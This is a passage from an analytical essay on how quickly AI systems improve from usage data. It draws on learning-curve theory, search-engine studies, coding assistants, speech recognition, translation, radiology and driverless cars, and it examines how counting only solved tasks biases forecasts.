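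The last column follows from b if F is zero and the curve keeps its shape. In the two prediction rows, the measure is a penalty for giving low probability to the text that came next, so halving it does not necessarily halve the number of mistakes.

Earlier theory had mostly predicted that b would be 0.5 or 1, which would make learning much faster. The value of b also depends on the scoring rule. For the same networks and photographs, b is 0.309 if only the first guess counts and 0.488 if any of five guesses can be correct. A forecaster therefore can't assume that b is the same on two benchmarks, even for the same task.

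These values are for 2017 models and come from fixed datasets rather than from use. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) extended the work by projecting how much data each task would need to reach a target error rate. Language tasks needed the most because their values of b were the lowest.

To apply the formula to the two-to-five-year claim, suppose a system gets 20% of cases wrong and a trained expert gets 5% wrong. With no floor, the system has to cut its error to a quarter to match the expert, which takes 4^(1/b) times as much data. That is about 100 times as much if b is 0.3 and about a million times as much if b is 0.1. Even a floor below the expert's error makes this harder. With a floor of 3%, the removable error has to fall from 17% to 2%, a factor of 8.5 rather than 4.

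| Floor F | b | Data needed | Years if data grow tenfold a year | Years if data double every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3 | about 100 times | 2 | 7 |
| 0% | 0.1 | about 1 million times | 6 | 20 |
| 3% | 0.3 | about 1,250 times | 3 | 10 |
| 3% | 0.1 | about 2 billion times | 9 | 31 |
| 6% | any | no amount is enough | never | never |

Only two rows fall inside the two-to-five-year band, and only if the data grow tenfold every year. The numbers are invented, but they show that the claim holds only if the curve is fairly steep, the floor is low and the data grow very fast.

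Fast growth in data is more realistic for a system that starts with little. Suppose the number of users stays constant in the easiest row, where F is zero and b is 0.3. A system that reached 20% error after its first week of data will have a hundred times as much data in about two years. If it needed a year of data to reach 20%, the same increase takes about a century. A newly released system that learns quickly from a small amount of data could therefore meet the claim without gaining users, while an established one could miss it by decades.

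### What changes the curve

Hestness and colleagues found that improving a model's design reduced its error by about the same proportion at every amount of data, which corresponds to a smaller a in the formula, but left b unchanged. Halving a reduces the removable error as much as multiplying the data by 2^(1/b), which is about 10 times if b is 0.3 and about 1,000 times if b is 0.1. The same improvement in design is therefore equivalent to more extra data when b is small, because each increase in data then reduces the error less.

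ImageNet shows how much better learning methods can matter, since the lowest error rate fell from 15.3% to 3.6% in three years on a fixed set of photographs. Assuming Baidu's b of 0.488 and no floor on the error, the same improvement from data alone would have required about 20 times as many photographs. This is a problem for the strong claim, which doesn't rely on better learning methods.

The floor has several causes, each with a different remedy. One is a model too small to absorb the data. In Baidu's speech tests, a model with 1.7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million stopped at around 860 hours. A larger model removes that part of the floor. Another cause is wrong labels, so better labels in both the training and test data help. A system trained on graders' mistakes will reproduce some of them,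 and mistakes in the test data cause correct answers to be marked wrong.

More data can't supply information that the system never receives. Jain notes that sometimes even a model with perfect knowledge and reasoning couldn't tell what a Tab user will do next. In timber grading, a camera can't show a knot hidden inside a board, however many boards it photographs, but an X-ray scanner might. A new sensor can lower the minimum error rate the system can reach, though the system then has to collect data with it.

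It is harder to say what would raise b. Hestness and colleagues tried different model designs and training methods, but none of them raised it. They suggested changing the data instead, for example by filtering it or generating new variations.

Data from use might improve a system more per example than Baidu's experiments suggest, because Baidu used random samples, while data feedback responds to the system's own mistakes. But users mostly bring common cases, which a system soon handles well, and the remaining errors may be in rare ones, such as unusual events in driving. Baidu's experiments can't show which effect is larger.

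### Evidence from shops and search engines

Amazon's sales forecasts are a useful test because the company's data grew both in the number of products and in the length of each product's sales history. Statistical theory predicts that both kinds of growth reduce error, with diminishing returns. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2019) found that forecasts improved as a product's history grew longer but hardly at all as the number of products rose.

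Wide deployment may not always make up for slow learning, because a company can add many products or users at once, but each product's sales history grows only as time passes. How far this limit applies to other tasks depends on whether the system can learn about one case from another. Data on garden hose sales may do little to help a system predict sales of novels, whereas a programming mistake in one company's code may well recur in another's.

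Search engines have had data from use for much longer than coding assistants have. The usual measure of their quality is the click-through rate, the share of searches in which the user clicks on a result. *Scale Effects in Web Search*, by He, Kannan and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, used the logs of two large search engines. Across all searches, the rate was around 20% higher for queries with a long history than for those with little. But people may search more often for things that are easy to find, so the paper also followed thousands of new queries as they became moderately popular. Their click-through rate rose by only about 2 to 3%, and faster while data were scarce.

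A gain that small can still matter. In a hypothetical example from He and colleagues, existing search engines succeed on 70% of rare queries and a newcomer could reach 60% with standard methods, so two or three points would be 20 to 30% of the gap. They also found that data on one query can help with others. When they grouped 1.1 billion rare queries by what the user was looking for, there were a tenth as many distinct aims as queries.

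In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) give the most recent estimate of the curve. They sampled 43,991 queries that were new to Microsoft's Bing and followed each for a year. The click-through rate for the top result rose almost exactly with the logarithm of the number of past searches, so each doubling of the data added about the same amount. A power law with a small b looks much the same over a limited range. They estimate that access to all of Google's data would raise Bing's rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this part of their work more speculative than the rest, because it extends a curve from new queries to popular ones and relies on strong assumptions.

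Google and Bing already had years of data, so they were probably on the flat part of the curve. A young system would start on the steep part, so these results don't show that data from use hardly help. Search also has no human level to measure against, since nobody ranks web pages by hand for comparison. The studies do show that a large and constant supply of data doesn't keep a system improving at its early pace.

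### Does a better product bring more data?

The flywheel idea adds a step to the loop, in which improvement attracts users who supply more data. Without this step, a system's data might never grow tenfold in a year. Allcott and colleagues tested it in a field experiment with 2,354 people. They paid some Google users to switch to Bing and, for part of that group, secretly reversed the order of Bing's unpaid results. The users noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9, so the true effect could be zero or as large as nine points. The link between quality and use seems weak, at least in this market.

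The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright argue in *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* that people usually overestimate the lasting advantage a company gets from the flywheel. The advantage depends partly on the shape of the learning curve, because a rival can catch up easily if the curve soon flattens. A steep curve that soon flattens is therefore bad for a company that wants to keep rivals out, but it gives a system a short crossing time if the flat part lies above the human bar.

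Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, also distinguish learning across users, which pools everyone's data, from learning within one user's history. A model that has learned from millions of other people may still not produce podcast transcripts the way Patel prefers. To replace the person he pays, it would have to learn from Patel's own corrections, and he can supply only a limited number.

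### What retraining did for coding assistants

Cursor reports that its retrained Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous model and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If programmers did the same amount of work with each model, they accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the improvement therefore came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected. That makes the editor less distracting, but it isn't much evidence that the model became better at writing code.

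Jackson and colleagues report A/B test results for an earlier version of Composer, 1.5. The model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These measures are better evidence of good work than a key press is, and the A/B test makes it easier to credit the change to the new version. But the company gives no margins of error and doesn't say how often edits remained in the code before the new version.

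Neither result includes a human baseline, so neither shows how long a model takes to reach human level. Measuring that would require comparing the model's edits with a programmer's on the same requests, and repeating the comparison as the data grew. The Cursor results do show that a company can collect usage data from a commercial product, train the model on it and release the update within hours, with measurable gains.

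A system can be in use for years before its developer trains on data from that use. GitHub Copilot was in use by 2022, but GitHub says it built its first models from public data and hand-written code samples. It began training on Microsoft employees' interactions only in the year or so before its March 2026 announcement, and reports that acceptance rates then rose in several programming languages. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) extended this training to other users' interactions from 24 April, unless they opt out. Business and Enterprise customers are exempt, which excludes a lot of professional work.

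For Copilot, then, a crossing time counted from first deployment would include several years in which its main models apparently learned little from use.

### Too poor to be used

The loop can't start if the system works too badly for anyone to want to use it, as with the timber-grading program in its early years. Allcott and colleagues quote Britain's competition regulator, which described a similar "catch 22" in search in 2020. The regulator said that measures to steer people towards rival search engines wouldn't work well enough until those rivals had the data to improve their results.

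Developers usually get around this by starting with something other than data from use. GitHub started with public code. Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments, then uses real interactions to correct for the simulation's errors. Jackson and colleagues note that simulation is much easier for code than for robotics, because a computer can simulate another computer very closely. They find the person giving the instructions harder to simulate. Where there is neither a large body of existing examples nor a good simulator, the years before the first useful version may be the longest stage of a system's development.

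A company can also pay people to try its product. In the search experiment, 58% of Google users accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and a third of those who switched chose to keep Bing afterwards. Many said it was better than they had expected. Low use can therefore come from unfamiliarity as well as poor quality, and paying people to try a product can fix unfamiliarity. Payments will help less if the system does the job badly, since people are likely to leave when the payments stop.

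### When a system's outputs shape its own data

Even a widely used system gets data only on the actions it took. A lender sees whether its borrowers repaid, but it never finds out whether the applicants it turned down would have. If its software wrongly rejects some type of applicant, the repayment records won't show the mistake. Similarly, when Tab shows no suggestion, it gets no data on whether the user would have accepted one.

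Search engines influence their data more directly, because people tend to click on results near the top. *An engine not a camera* (2024) measured how often people clicked on Google results under different arrangements of the page, and found that rearranging the results changed the clicks. If a search engine counted every click as a vote for quality, a mediocre page ranked first would collect clicks because of its position, and those clicks would keep it there. The number of examples (n in the learning curve) would grow without reducing the error.

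The standard remedy is to vary the system's behaviour on purpose. A search engine can swap two results for a small share of users, and a lender can approve a few applicants it would normally refuse. Tab's training method already depends on some randomness, since it has to try different actions to learn which earn a higher reward. A bad code suggestion delays a programmer by a second or two, so Cursor can experiment constantly. A lender loses money when a borrower in the experiment doesn't repay, and a hospital could not ethically give patients a diagnosis it believed to be wrong as an experiment.

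## Systems that have had years of data from use: speech, translation, radiology and driving

People have used some kinds of AI system for long enough to test the claim directly. For each kind, the table shows the time between when the public or professionals began using such a system and an early claim that one had matched people.

| Task | Start of use | Human-level claim | Years | Human bar | Did that system learn from use? |
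|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice search | 2007 | 2011, Google | 4 | Google's own testers | Yes |
| Transcribing phone conversations | 2007 | 2016, Microsoft | 9 | Professional transcribers | No |
| Chinese-to-English news | 2006 | 2018, Microsoft | 12 | Human translations, judged by the sentence | No |
| Reading mammograms | 1998 | 2019, European researchers | 21 | Average of 101 radiologists | No |
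| Driving in parts of some US cities | 2009, with test drivers | 2023, Waymo | 14 | Average local drivers | Yes |

Only two of the systems in the table learned from use, and they took four and fourteen years. The other three learned from fixed collections of examples, although companies had been offering similar products for years.

### Speech recognition

GOOG-411, a free telephone directory of local businesses, was Google's first large source of speech from the public. It launched in April 2007 (Fortt, 2007, *New Google Voice Local Search offers free 411 service*). Callers said a city and state, then the name or type of a business. Bacchiani, Beaufays and colleagues, who built the service, improved it in repeated rounds and raised the share of requests it correctly accepted by 25 percentage points. Its model of business names improved almost linearly with the logarithm of the amount of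 training data, and the same diminishing returns later appeared at Bing.

The calls also helped Google start on a harder task, voice search. According to MIT Technology Review (2008), they were the main source of audio for training the system, which *Google Search by Voice* (Schalkwyk, 2010) dates to November 2008. By July 2011, Google was continuously adding users' spoken queries to the training set. Google Research's *Google Americas Faculty Summit Day 1* (2011) reports that the company had found its system at least as accurate as its human testers.

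The system learned from use and reached a human benchmark four years after the first public calls, so it fits the claim well. But Google made the comparison itself, with its own testers as the benchmark, and search queries are short. The system also had help from text, since its training covered over 230 billion words. More data from use didn't always help. *Language Modeling for Automatic Speech Recognition Meets the Web*, another Google study, found that people's searches change over time, so adding more old queries brought diminishing returns and could make the model slightly worse.

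The best-known claim of human-level speech recognition concerns a harder task, transcribing telephone conversations. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) tested Microsoft's system on Switchboard, a set of recorded calls in which strangers discuss a set topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like.

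Researchers had long put the human error rate at 4%, but Microsoft's team could trace that figure only to a "personal communication". To get a better estimate, they added the test recordings to the weekly batch that a commercial firm was already transcribing for Microsoft, without telling the transcribers. One person transcribed each recording and another corrected it. This measured how professionals perform on an ordinary working day, which is a sensible standard for judging whether a system could replace them, but it understates the best that people can do.

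IBM's researchers thought the resulting human error rate was high. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, hired three transcribers with good records and had a senior colleague check their work. The first pass alone took 12 to 14 times as long as the recordings.

| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
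| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's 2016 system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's 2017 system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Microsoft's margin on Switchboard was 0.1 points, or about 21 words in a test of 21,400. Measured against IBM's best transcriber, neither company's system had reached human level on either test, and both were far from it on CallHome. In August 2017, *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) reported an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, equal to IBM's human figure.

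So the stricter bar delayed the Switchboard result by only about a year. The bigger problem was that Switchboard had become easy for machines. Saon and colleagues point out that 36 of its 40 test speakers also appear in the training recordings, some in as many as eight other conversations, and that their models were very good at memorising how particular people speak. CallHome's speakers and style were less like those in the training recordings, which probably explains much of the difference.

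Commercial systems did much worse still on speakers who were less represented in their training data. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested products from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's product did best, but its 15% error rate for white speakers was still about three times the company's Switchboard figure. If an error rate above 50% makes a transcript useless, the products produced useless transcripts for 23% of the clips of Black speakers and 1.6% of the clips of white speakers.

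The systems' vocabularies included nearly all the words that both groups used, and the gap remained when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. Koenecke and colleagues therefore attribute the gap to the part of the software that turns sound into words, and suggest training it on more varied speech. Data from use won't necessarily supply that variety. Google at first turned voice search off by default outside the United States, because it had been trained largely on American callers to GOOG-411. People also have a reason to stop using a product that transcribes their speech badly, which would leave even less of their speech to train it on.

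The gap has not reliably closed since. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings of English in different accents. It compared the accent with the highest average error in each set with mainstream American English, or with standard southern British English in one set. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points. It shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it had recently grown again. On one set, the error rate for the accent with the highest average error rose by 65 points from one system to the next.

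Those 16 systems came from different organisations with different aims, so their results don't show how one product learns from its users. But the results count against the expectation that larger models and datasets will fix the problem by themselves. Metzger and colleagues argue that developers rarely notice such setbacks, because only 12 of the 61 benchmark evaluations in the systems' technical reports took any account of accents.

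Targeted data can help a great deal. *TRIDENT* (2025) describes earlier work on Jamaican Patois in which OpenAI's large Whisper model got 89% of words wrong, while a smaller version trained further on Patois got 30% wrong. The researchers had only about 43 hours of recordings. They fitted a learning curve on which halving the error takes about 13 times as much data. Getting from 30% to 5% would take nearly 800 times as much, or over 30,000 hours, if the curve held that far.

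People also used to be clearly better than AI systems at recognising speech in noise, but newer systems can beat ordinary listeners. In *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026), 20 people transcribed short recordings with heavy background noise, which they could pause and replay, and got 85.6% of the words right. Nvidia's Parakeet model, which trained on about 120,000 hours of speech, got 95.0%. An older model trained mainly to recognise clean speech got 58.2%.

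Results were more mixed for speech damaged by a bad radio link. In *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025), people identified license plate numbers in damaged radio messages more accurately than Google's recogniser did, but a Whisper-based system beat people in some conditions with short bursts of errors. Whisper can also fail in ways a person wouldn't. On some recordings that de Oliveira and colleagues had run through noise-removal software, it repeated itself so often that it made more than twenty errors for every word spoken.

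*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) publicly compares 86 speech recognition systems. In March 2026 the lowest average error rate was 5.42% on short English clips and 7.32% on longer recordings. The leaderboard has no human scores, but *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) compares software with people on American religious radio. The software's transcripts differed from a person's by 5.14%, and two people's transcripts differed from each other by 2.57%. Radio speech is fairly clear, so nineteen years after GOOG-411, at least one working system still makes about twice as many errors as a careful person on some ordinary recordings.

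### Translation

Google Translate launched in 2006, and by 2016 it was translating over 100 billion words a day. It lets users suggest better translations, so it has had data from use for most of its history. But most people use a translation service because they can't read one of the two languages. Someone who pastes in a Chinese news story can tell that the English is clumsy, but not that the translation has reversed the meaning of a sentence. Professional translators who correct machine drafts give much better feedback, but there are far fewer of them.

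Microsoft made the first prominent claim of human parity twelve years after that launch. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) describes a system that learned from existing translations and other text rather than from users' corrections. Microsoft's researchers defined parity as "no statistically significant difference" between the scores that people give the machine's translations and the scores they give human ones.

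Under this definition, a weak test makes parity easier to reach. If the test has few sentences, or the judges disagree a lot, a real difference may not be statistically significant. A stricter definition would set in advance how much worse the machine could be and still count as equal, and would require evidence that the true gap was smaller. Microsoft used a fairly large sample, but its judges scored sentences one at a time and were not professional translators.

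Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, had professional translators compare output from Microsoft's translation system with human translations of the same news articles. The translators preferred the human version more strongly when they read whole articles than when they saw single sentences. A sentence can be correct by itself but wrong in context, for example if it gives a company a different name from the one used two lines earlier. Such errors make up a larger share of the remaining errors as machine translation improves.

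Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) also found, in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, that part of the Chinese test material had been translated from English, so the systems were translating it back. Translated text tends to be simpler and more regular than original writing, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. On articles originally written in Chinese, the human translations were better than the machine translations. Professional translators who judged the work agreed with one another more than non-experts did and were more reliable at telling human from machine translations.

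Later claims met similar objections. In 2019, systems matched or beat the human translations in several results at WMT, an annual translation contest. Toral re-ran the comparisons in 2020 with better judges and more context, and rejected every claim except parity for English to German. If the count starts in 2016, when Google switched its main language pairs to neural networks, that pair took about three years. But *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) had professional translators mark individual errors in the output of the best systems from the 2020 contest. It again found a clear preference for human work, including from English to German, so whether even that pair had reached human level depended on how the judges scored the translations.

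Since then, the leading systems in the contest have been general-purpose language models. The organisers of the 2025 contest, who subtitled their findings *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*, chose harder texts, gave systems whole documents to translate and used professional judges. The change suggests that translating ordinary news no longer separates the best systems very well. That is some evidence that they translate ordinary text in major languages at a human level, but much weaker evidence that they do so for rarer languages or for contracts in which one wrong clause could be expensive.

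### Radiology

When Hinton made his forecast in 2016, radiologists had already used image-reading software for years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first system for marking suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998. In 2007 Fenton, Taplin and colleagues compared screening at 43 American facilities, seven of which had installed such software. Radiologists read mammograms less accurately after the software was installed, largely because it led them to recall more healthy women.

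Years of use did not fix this, and the programs had no way to improve quickly from use. Manufacturers had to freeze a program to get it approved, so it could improve only when they collected new images and outcomes and released another version. Outcomes also take time to become known. A biopsy may confirm a cancer within weeks, but the only sign of a missed cancer may be a diagnosis a year or two later, perhaps at a different hospital.

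Image reading improved anyway once developers turned to deep learning. In 2019, Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues compared a mammogram-reading program with 101 radiologists on 2,652 examinations. The program was about as accurate as the average radiologist and more accurate than roughly 60% of them. This result came within three years of Hinton's forecast and supports it for one kind of image. However, the examinations came from earlier studies with far more cancers than ordinary screening would find, so it was still a laboratory result.

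Other programs lost accuracy at new hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays, then tested them on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training images. In three of five comparisons, the networks performed significantly worse on these than on X-rays from the original hospitals. They could identify which hospital an X-ray came from almost perfectly. Since some hospitals had many more pneumonia patients than others, this helped the networks predict pneumonia in training but was misleading elsewhere.

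The best evidence from actual screening is MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. For half the women, a later version of the program from the 2019 comparison scored each mammogram for risk, and a second radiologist read only those with the highest scores. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. With the program, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same rate of false alarms. Final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 covered cancers diagnosed between screenings, which are often ones that screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which was enough to show that screening with AI was no worse, but not that it was better.

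MASAI shows that software can safely replace many second readings. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the study didn't test whether software can replace the first reading.

The five years Hinton predicted ended in 2021, and the ten he allowed for end in late 2026. The number of radiologists has not fallen. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, employed 55% more of them in 2025 than in 2016. Deena Mousa (2025) reports in Works in Progress that US training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology posts that year and that vacancies were at an all-time high. Three things help to explain this, apart from any shortfall in the software's accuracy.

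Reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also choose and supervise scans, talk to other doctors and patients, and teach. If software did all the reading and nothing else changed, a department would still need most of its radiologists' hours. Faster reading may also lead doctors to order more scans.

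Regulation is another barrier, though not a complete one. Since 2022, Europe has allowed one product, ChestLink, to report on chest X-rays without a radiologist, but only those it classifies as normal with high confidence. Its developers chose this part of the job because normal X-rays are common and relatively easy to clear. The narrow scope reflects the software's limits as well as legal ones.

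Liability matters because a hospital that lets software read scans alone has to know who pays when the software misses a tumour. Having a radiologist sign the report settles that question, even if the radiologist adds little accuracy. Testing whether accuracy alone would be enough for software to replace a specialist would require a task where regulators have let software decide without one and a manufacturer has accepted responsibility for the software's errors.

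AI screening for diabetic retinopathy comes close to human level. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that uses photographs of the retina to tell a family doctor whether a patient should see an eye specialist. No specialist needs to look at the photographs, and the manufacturer accepts liability for the program's performance. In the 900-patient trial that led to the approval, it had 87% sensitivity and 91% specificity.

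Google tried its own program in Thai clinics from late 2018, two years after the program matched ophthalmologists on stored photographs. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use it in 11 clinics. In the first six months, the program rejected 21% of 1,838 images because their quality was too low to grade. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms they couldn't darken, and slow internet connections delayed screening. A patient whose photograph was rejected might have to travel to another hospital, even if a nurse could see nothing wrong.

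The program still recognised the disease well when it had a usable image, and more training images would not have fixed the lighting in the clinics. Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) followed over 7,600 patients in Thailand's national screening programme. The program had 91% sensitivity, compared with 85% for the retina specialists who checked the same patients' photographs, and about the same specificity. So the lab result held up in practice after the clinics had dealt with cameras, lighting and referrals.

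### Driving

In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered a million dollars for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle travelled a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course of 132 miles. A forecaster who looked only at those nineteen months would have expected driverless cars very soon.

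Google hired several of the engineers from these races and began its self-driving car project in 2009. In 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use the cars within five years. The project became Waymo in 2016 and opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. Waymo added San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024, and by early 2026 it was giving about 400,000 paid rides a week in six US metropolitan areas.

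The cars provided feedback data from the start. When something went wrong, a test driver took over, and engineers used the recording to improve the software and then replayed the situation in simulation. Starting from 2009, Waymo took eleven years to offer public driverless rides and fourteen to publish good evidence that the rides were safer than human driving. That evidence came only three years after the opening in Phoenix, but counting from the opening leaves out most of the difficulty, as a late start date did for the timber-grading program.

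In the 2023 evidence, Waymo's cars drove 7.1 million miles without a driver and had 85% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. They found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. Waymo's own figures, which cover 127 million miles up to September 2025, show about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

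Waymo's employees did these analyses, which calls for some caution, but outsiders can check much of the work because companies must report driverless crashes to the federal government and Waymo publishes its data. The human crash rates come from police records for the same areas and types of road. Because people don't report every minor crash, the researchers adjust those rates upwards, and part of the estimated benefit depends on that adjustment. The reduction is also large for crashes in which an airbag goes off, which need less adjustment. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re also compared insurance claims from 25 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers, and found 92% fewer injury claims for the driverless cars.

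The comparison is with the average driver, including drunk, tired and speeding ones, rather than with a careful professional. The results also come from places that Waymo chose and mapped beforehand, with staff available to advise the cars in unclear situations. Within those limits, there is strong evidence that the cars cause fewer injuries. They don't yet replace drivers in general, since a taxi driver can also take a passenger out of town in the snow.

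### Why rare events take so long

Deaths are much harder to compare than injuries. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time. If the cars had exactly that rate, r, and deaths occurred independently, the chance of driving N miles without one would be

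P(no deaths) = e^(−rN)

If cars had the human rate of r deaths per mile, their chance of driving N miles without a death would be e^(−rN). For a death-free record to give 95% confidence that the cars are no worse than people, that chance must be at most 5%, so rN must be at least ln 20, or about 3.0. The human rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to do this.

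That is the easiest case, and a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes around 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the first calculation requires only about 4 million miles for them. This is why Waymo could make a good case on injuries in 2023 while there was still little evidence on deaths. At the national rate, 127 million miles of driving would lead to about 1.4 deaths on average, and to none about a quarter of the time. By the time Waymo's cars had driven that far, they had been in at least two fatal crashes, both caused when another vehicle ran into a stopped Waymo.

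Software changes make safety even harder to prove. Miles driven by last year's version are good evidence about this year's only if the new version is at least as safe, and a company that learns quickly from its data changes its software often.

Because some dangerous situations are rare, it takes a long time to train a driving system to handle them, as well as to prove that it can. If a situation comes up once in ten million miles, a fleet that drives a million miles a week will meet it about five times a year. If halving the error takes ten times as many examples, as it did for Baidu's speech models, the fleet will need about nine more years to go from five examples to fifty. In practice engineers don't wait that long, because they can simulate hundreds of variations of one incident, and what a car learns about one kind of obstacle may help with another. Both methods work only after someone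 has recognised the kind of situation.

Many such situations were hard to foresee. A driverless car from Cruise, which General Motors owned, drove into a construction site and stopped in wet concrete. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of another Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended the company's permits, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could handle a dead light, but so many of them stopped at once that they blocked streets, and the company paused its service. The same month, Waymo recalled its software because its cars in Austin had repeatedly passed stopped school buses.

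### Tesla's miles and Waymo's head start

The amount of data did not decide whether Tesla or Waymo opened a driverless service first. Tesla has sold cars with driver-assistance software since 2015 and can collect recordings from its customers. By early 2020 they had driven about 3 billion miles with the software switched on, while Waymo's cars had driven about 20 million miles on public roads. Waymo opened its driverless service that October, before Tesla, with less than a hundredth of Tesla's mileage.

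Tesla's forecasts were as confident as Brin's. In 2016 its chief executive, Elon Musk, promised that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he predicted a million robotaxis by the following year. Tesla began a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat of each car, and in January 2026 it began offering some rides there without an employee in the car. The software in customers' cars still required a driver to pay attention, although customers had by then driven over 7 billion miles with its more advanced version, Full Self-Driving.

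This comparison shows that a huge volume of data is not enough to come first, but it doesn't isolate the effect of data, because the two companies were attempting different things. Waymo's cars carry lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, as well as radar and cameras, and drive in areas Waymo has mapped in detail. They can be expensive because Waymo runs them as taxis. Tesla relies on cameras in cars that ordinary people can afford, and wants them to drive almost anywhere. That is a harder problem and might take far more data to solve.

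The companies' miles also differed in how useful they were for training. Most of Tesla's early miles were on highways, where little happens, and the company can upload and train on only a small part of what its cars record. A Tesla customer who takes over may have seen a danger or just wanted a different lane, whereas Waymo's engineers could ask their test drivers why they had intervened. Tesla's lead in useful data was therefore probably much smaller than its lead in miles.

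Tesla's service in Austin covers a limited area, as Waymo's does, which removes one of these differences. Even there, the company began with an employee in every car, although it already had data from billions of miles of driving. Musk wrote in January 2026 that safe driving without supervision would take roughly 10 billion miles of data, because "reality has a super long tail of complexity". If Tesla's cars soon match Waymo's injury record over a wide area without lidar or detailed maps, that will be good evidence that more data can make up for cheaper sensors, though it would still have taken about ten years from the first customers.

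## Why counting only the solved tasks misleads

A 2019 list of tasks on which machines had passed people would have left out driving, although engineers had been collecting data on it for ten years. Its slow progress would not have affected the list's average time to pass people until 2023, when driving would have joined the list at fourteen years.

Any list of solved tasks includes a task only once a machine succeeds at it, so quick successes get in early, slow ones get in late, and failures never do. Statisticians call a task that is still unsolved at the time of the count a censored case. If researchers have worked on it for ten years, its crossing time is more than ten years, but nobody knows how much more. A forecaster who drops the censored cases ignores evidence that some tasks take a long time. The games and image tests that AI Impacts timed are also all solved tasks. Most of them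 took decades, and adding unsolved ones would, if anything, make that record look even slower.

### A chart of popular benchmarks

A widely reproduced chart shows AI scores on a small set of benchmarks rising towards the human score and often past it, with scores on newer benchmarks mostly rising faster. An early version appeared in *Dynabench* (2021), a paper that proposed a new way of building language tests. Kiela, Thrush and colleagues updated the chart in *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023), and TIME magazine and Our World in Data redrew it for general readers.

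The caption in *Dynabench* describes the tasks as "popular benchmarks". They suited the paper's purpose of showing how quickly fixed tests stop being useful, but they are a poor sample of tasks in general. Researchers tend to adopt a benchmark when a computer can score it easily and they think they can make progress on it. A test on which every system stays near zero for years has little chance of becoming popular, and a task like running a building site is unlikely to become a benchmark at all.

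The scale also hides how much machines had to improve to match people. *Dynabench* sets the first machine score on each benchmark at minus one and the human score at zero, so every line starts at the same height. If people score 90% on two tests, and the first system scored 85% on one and 10% on the other, the chart shows the 5-point and 80-point gaps as equal.

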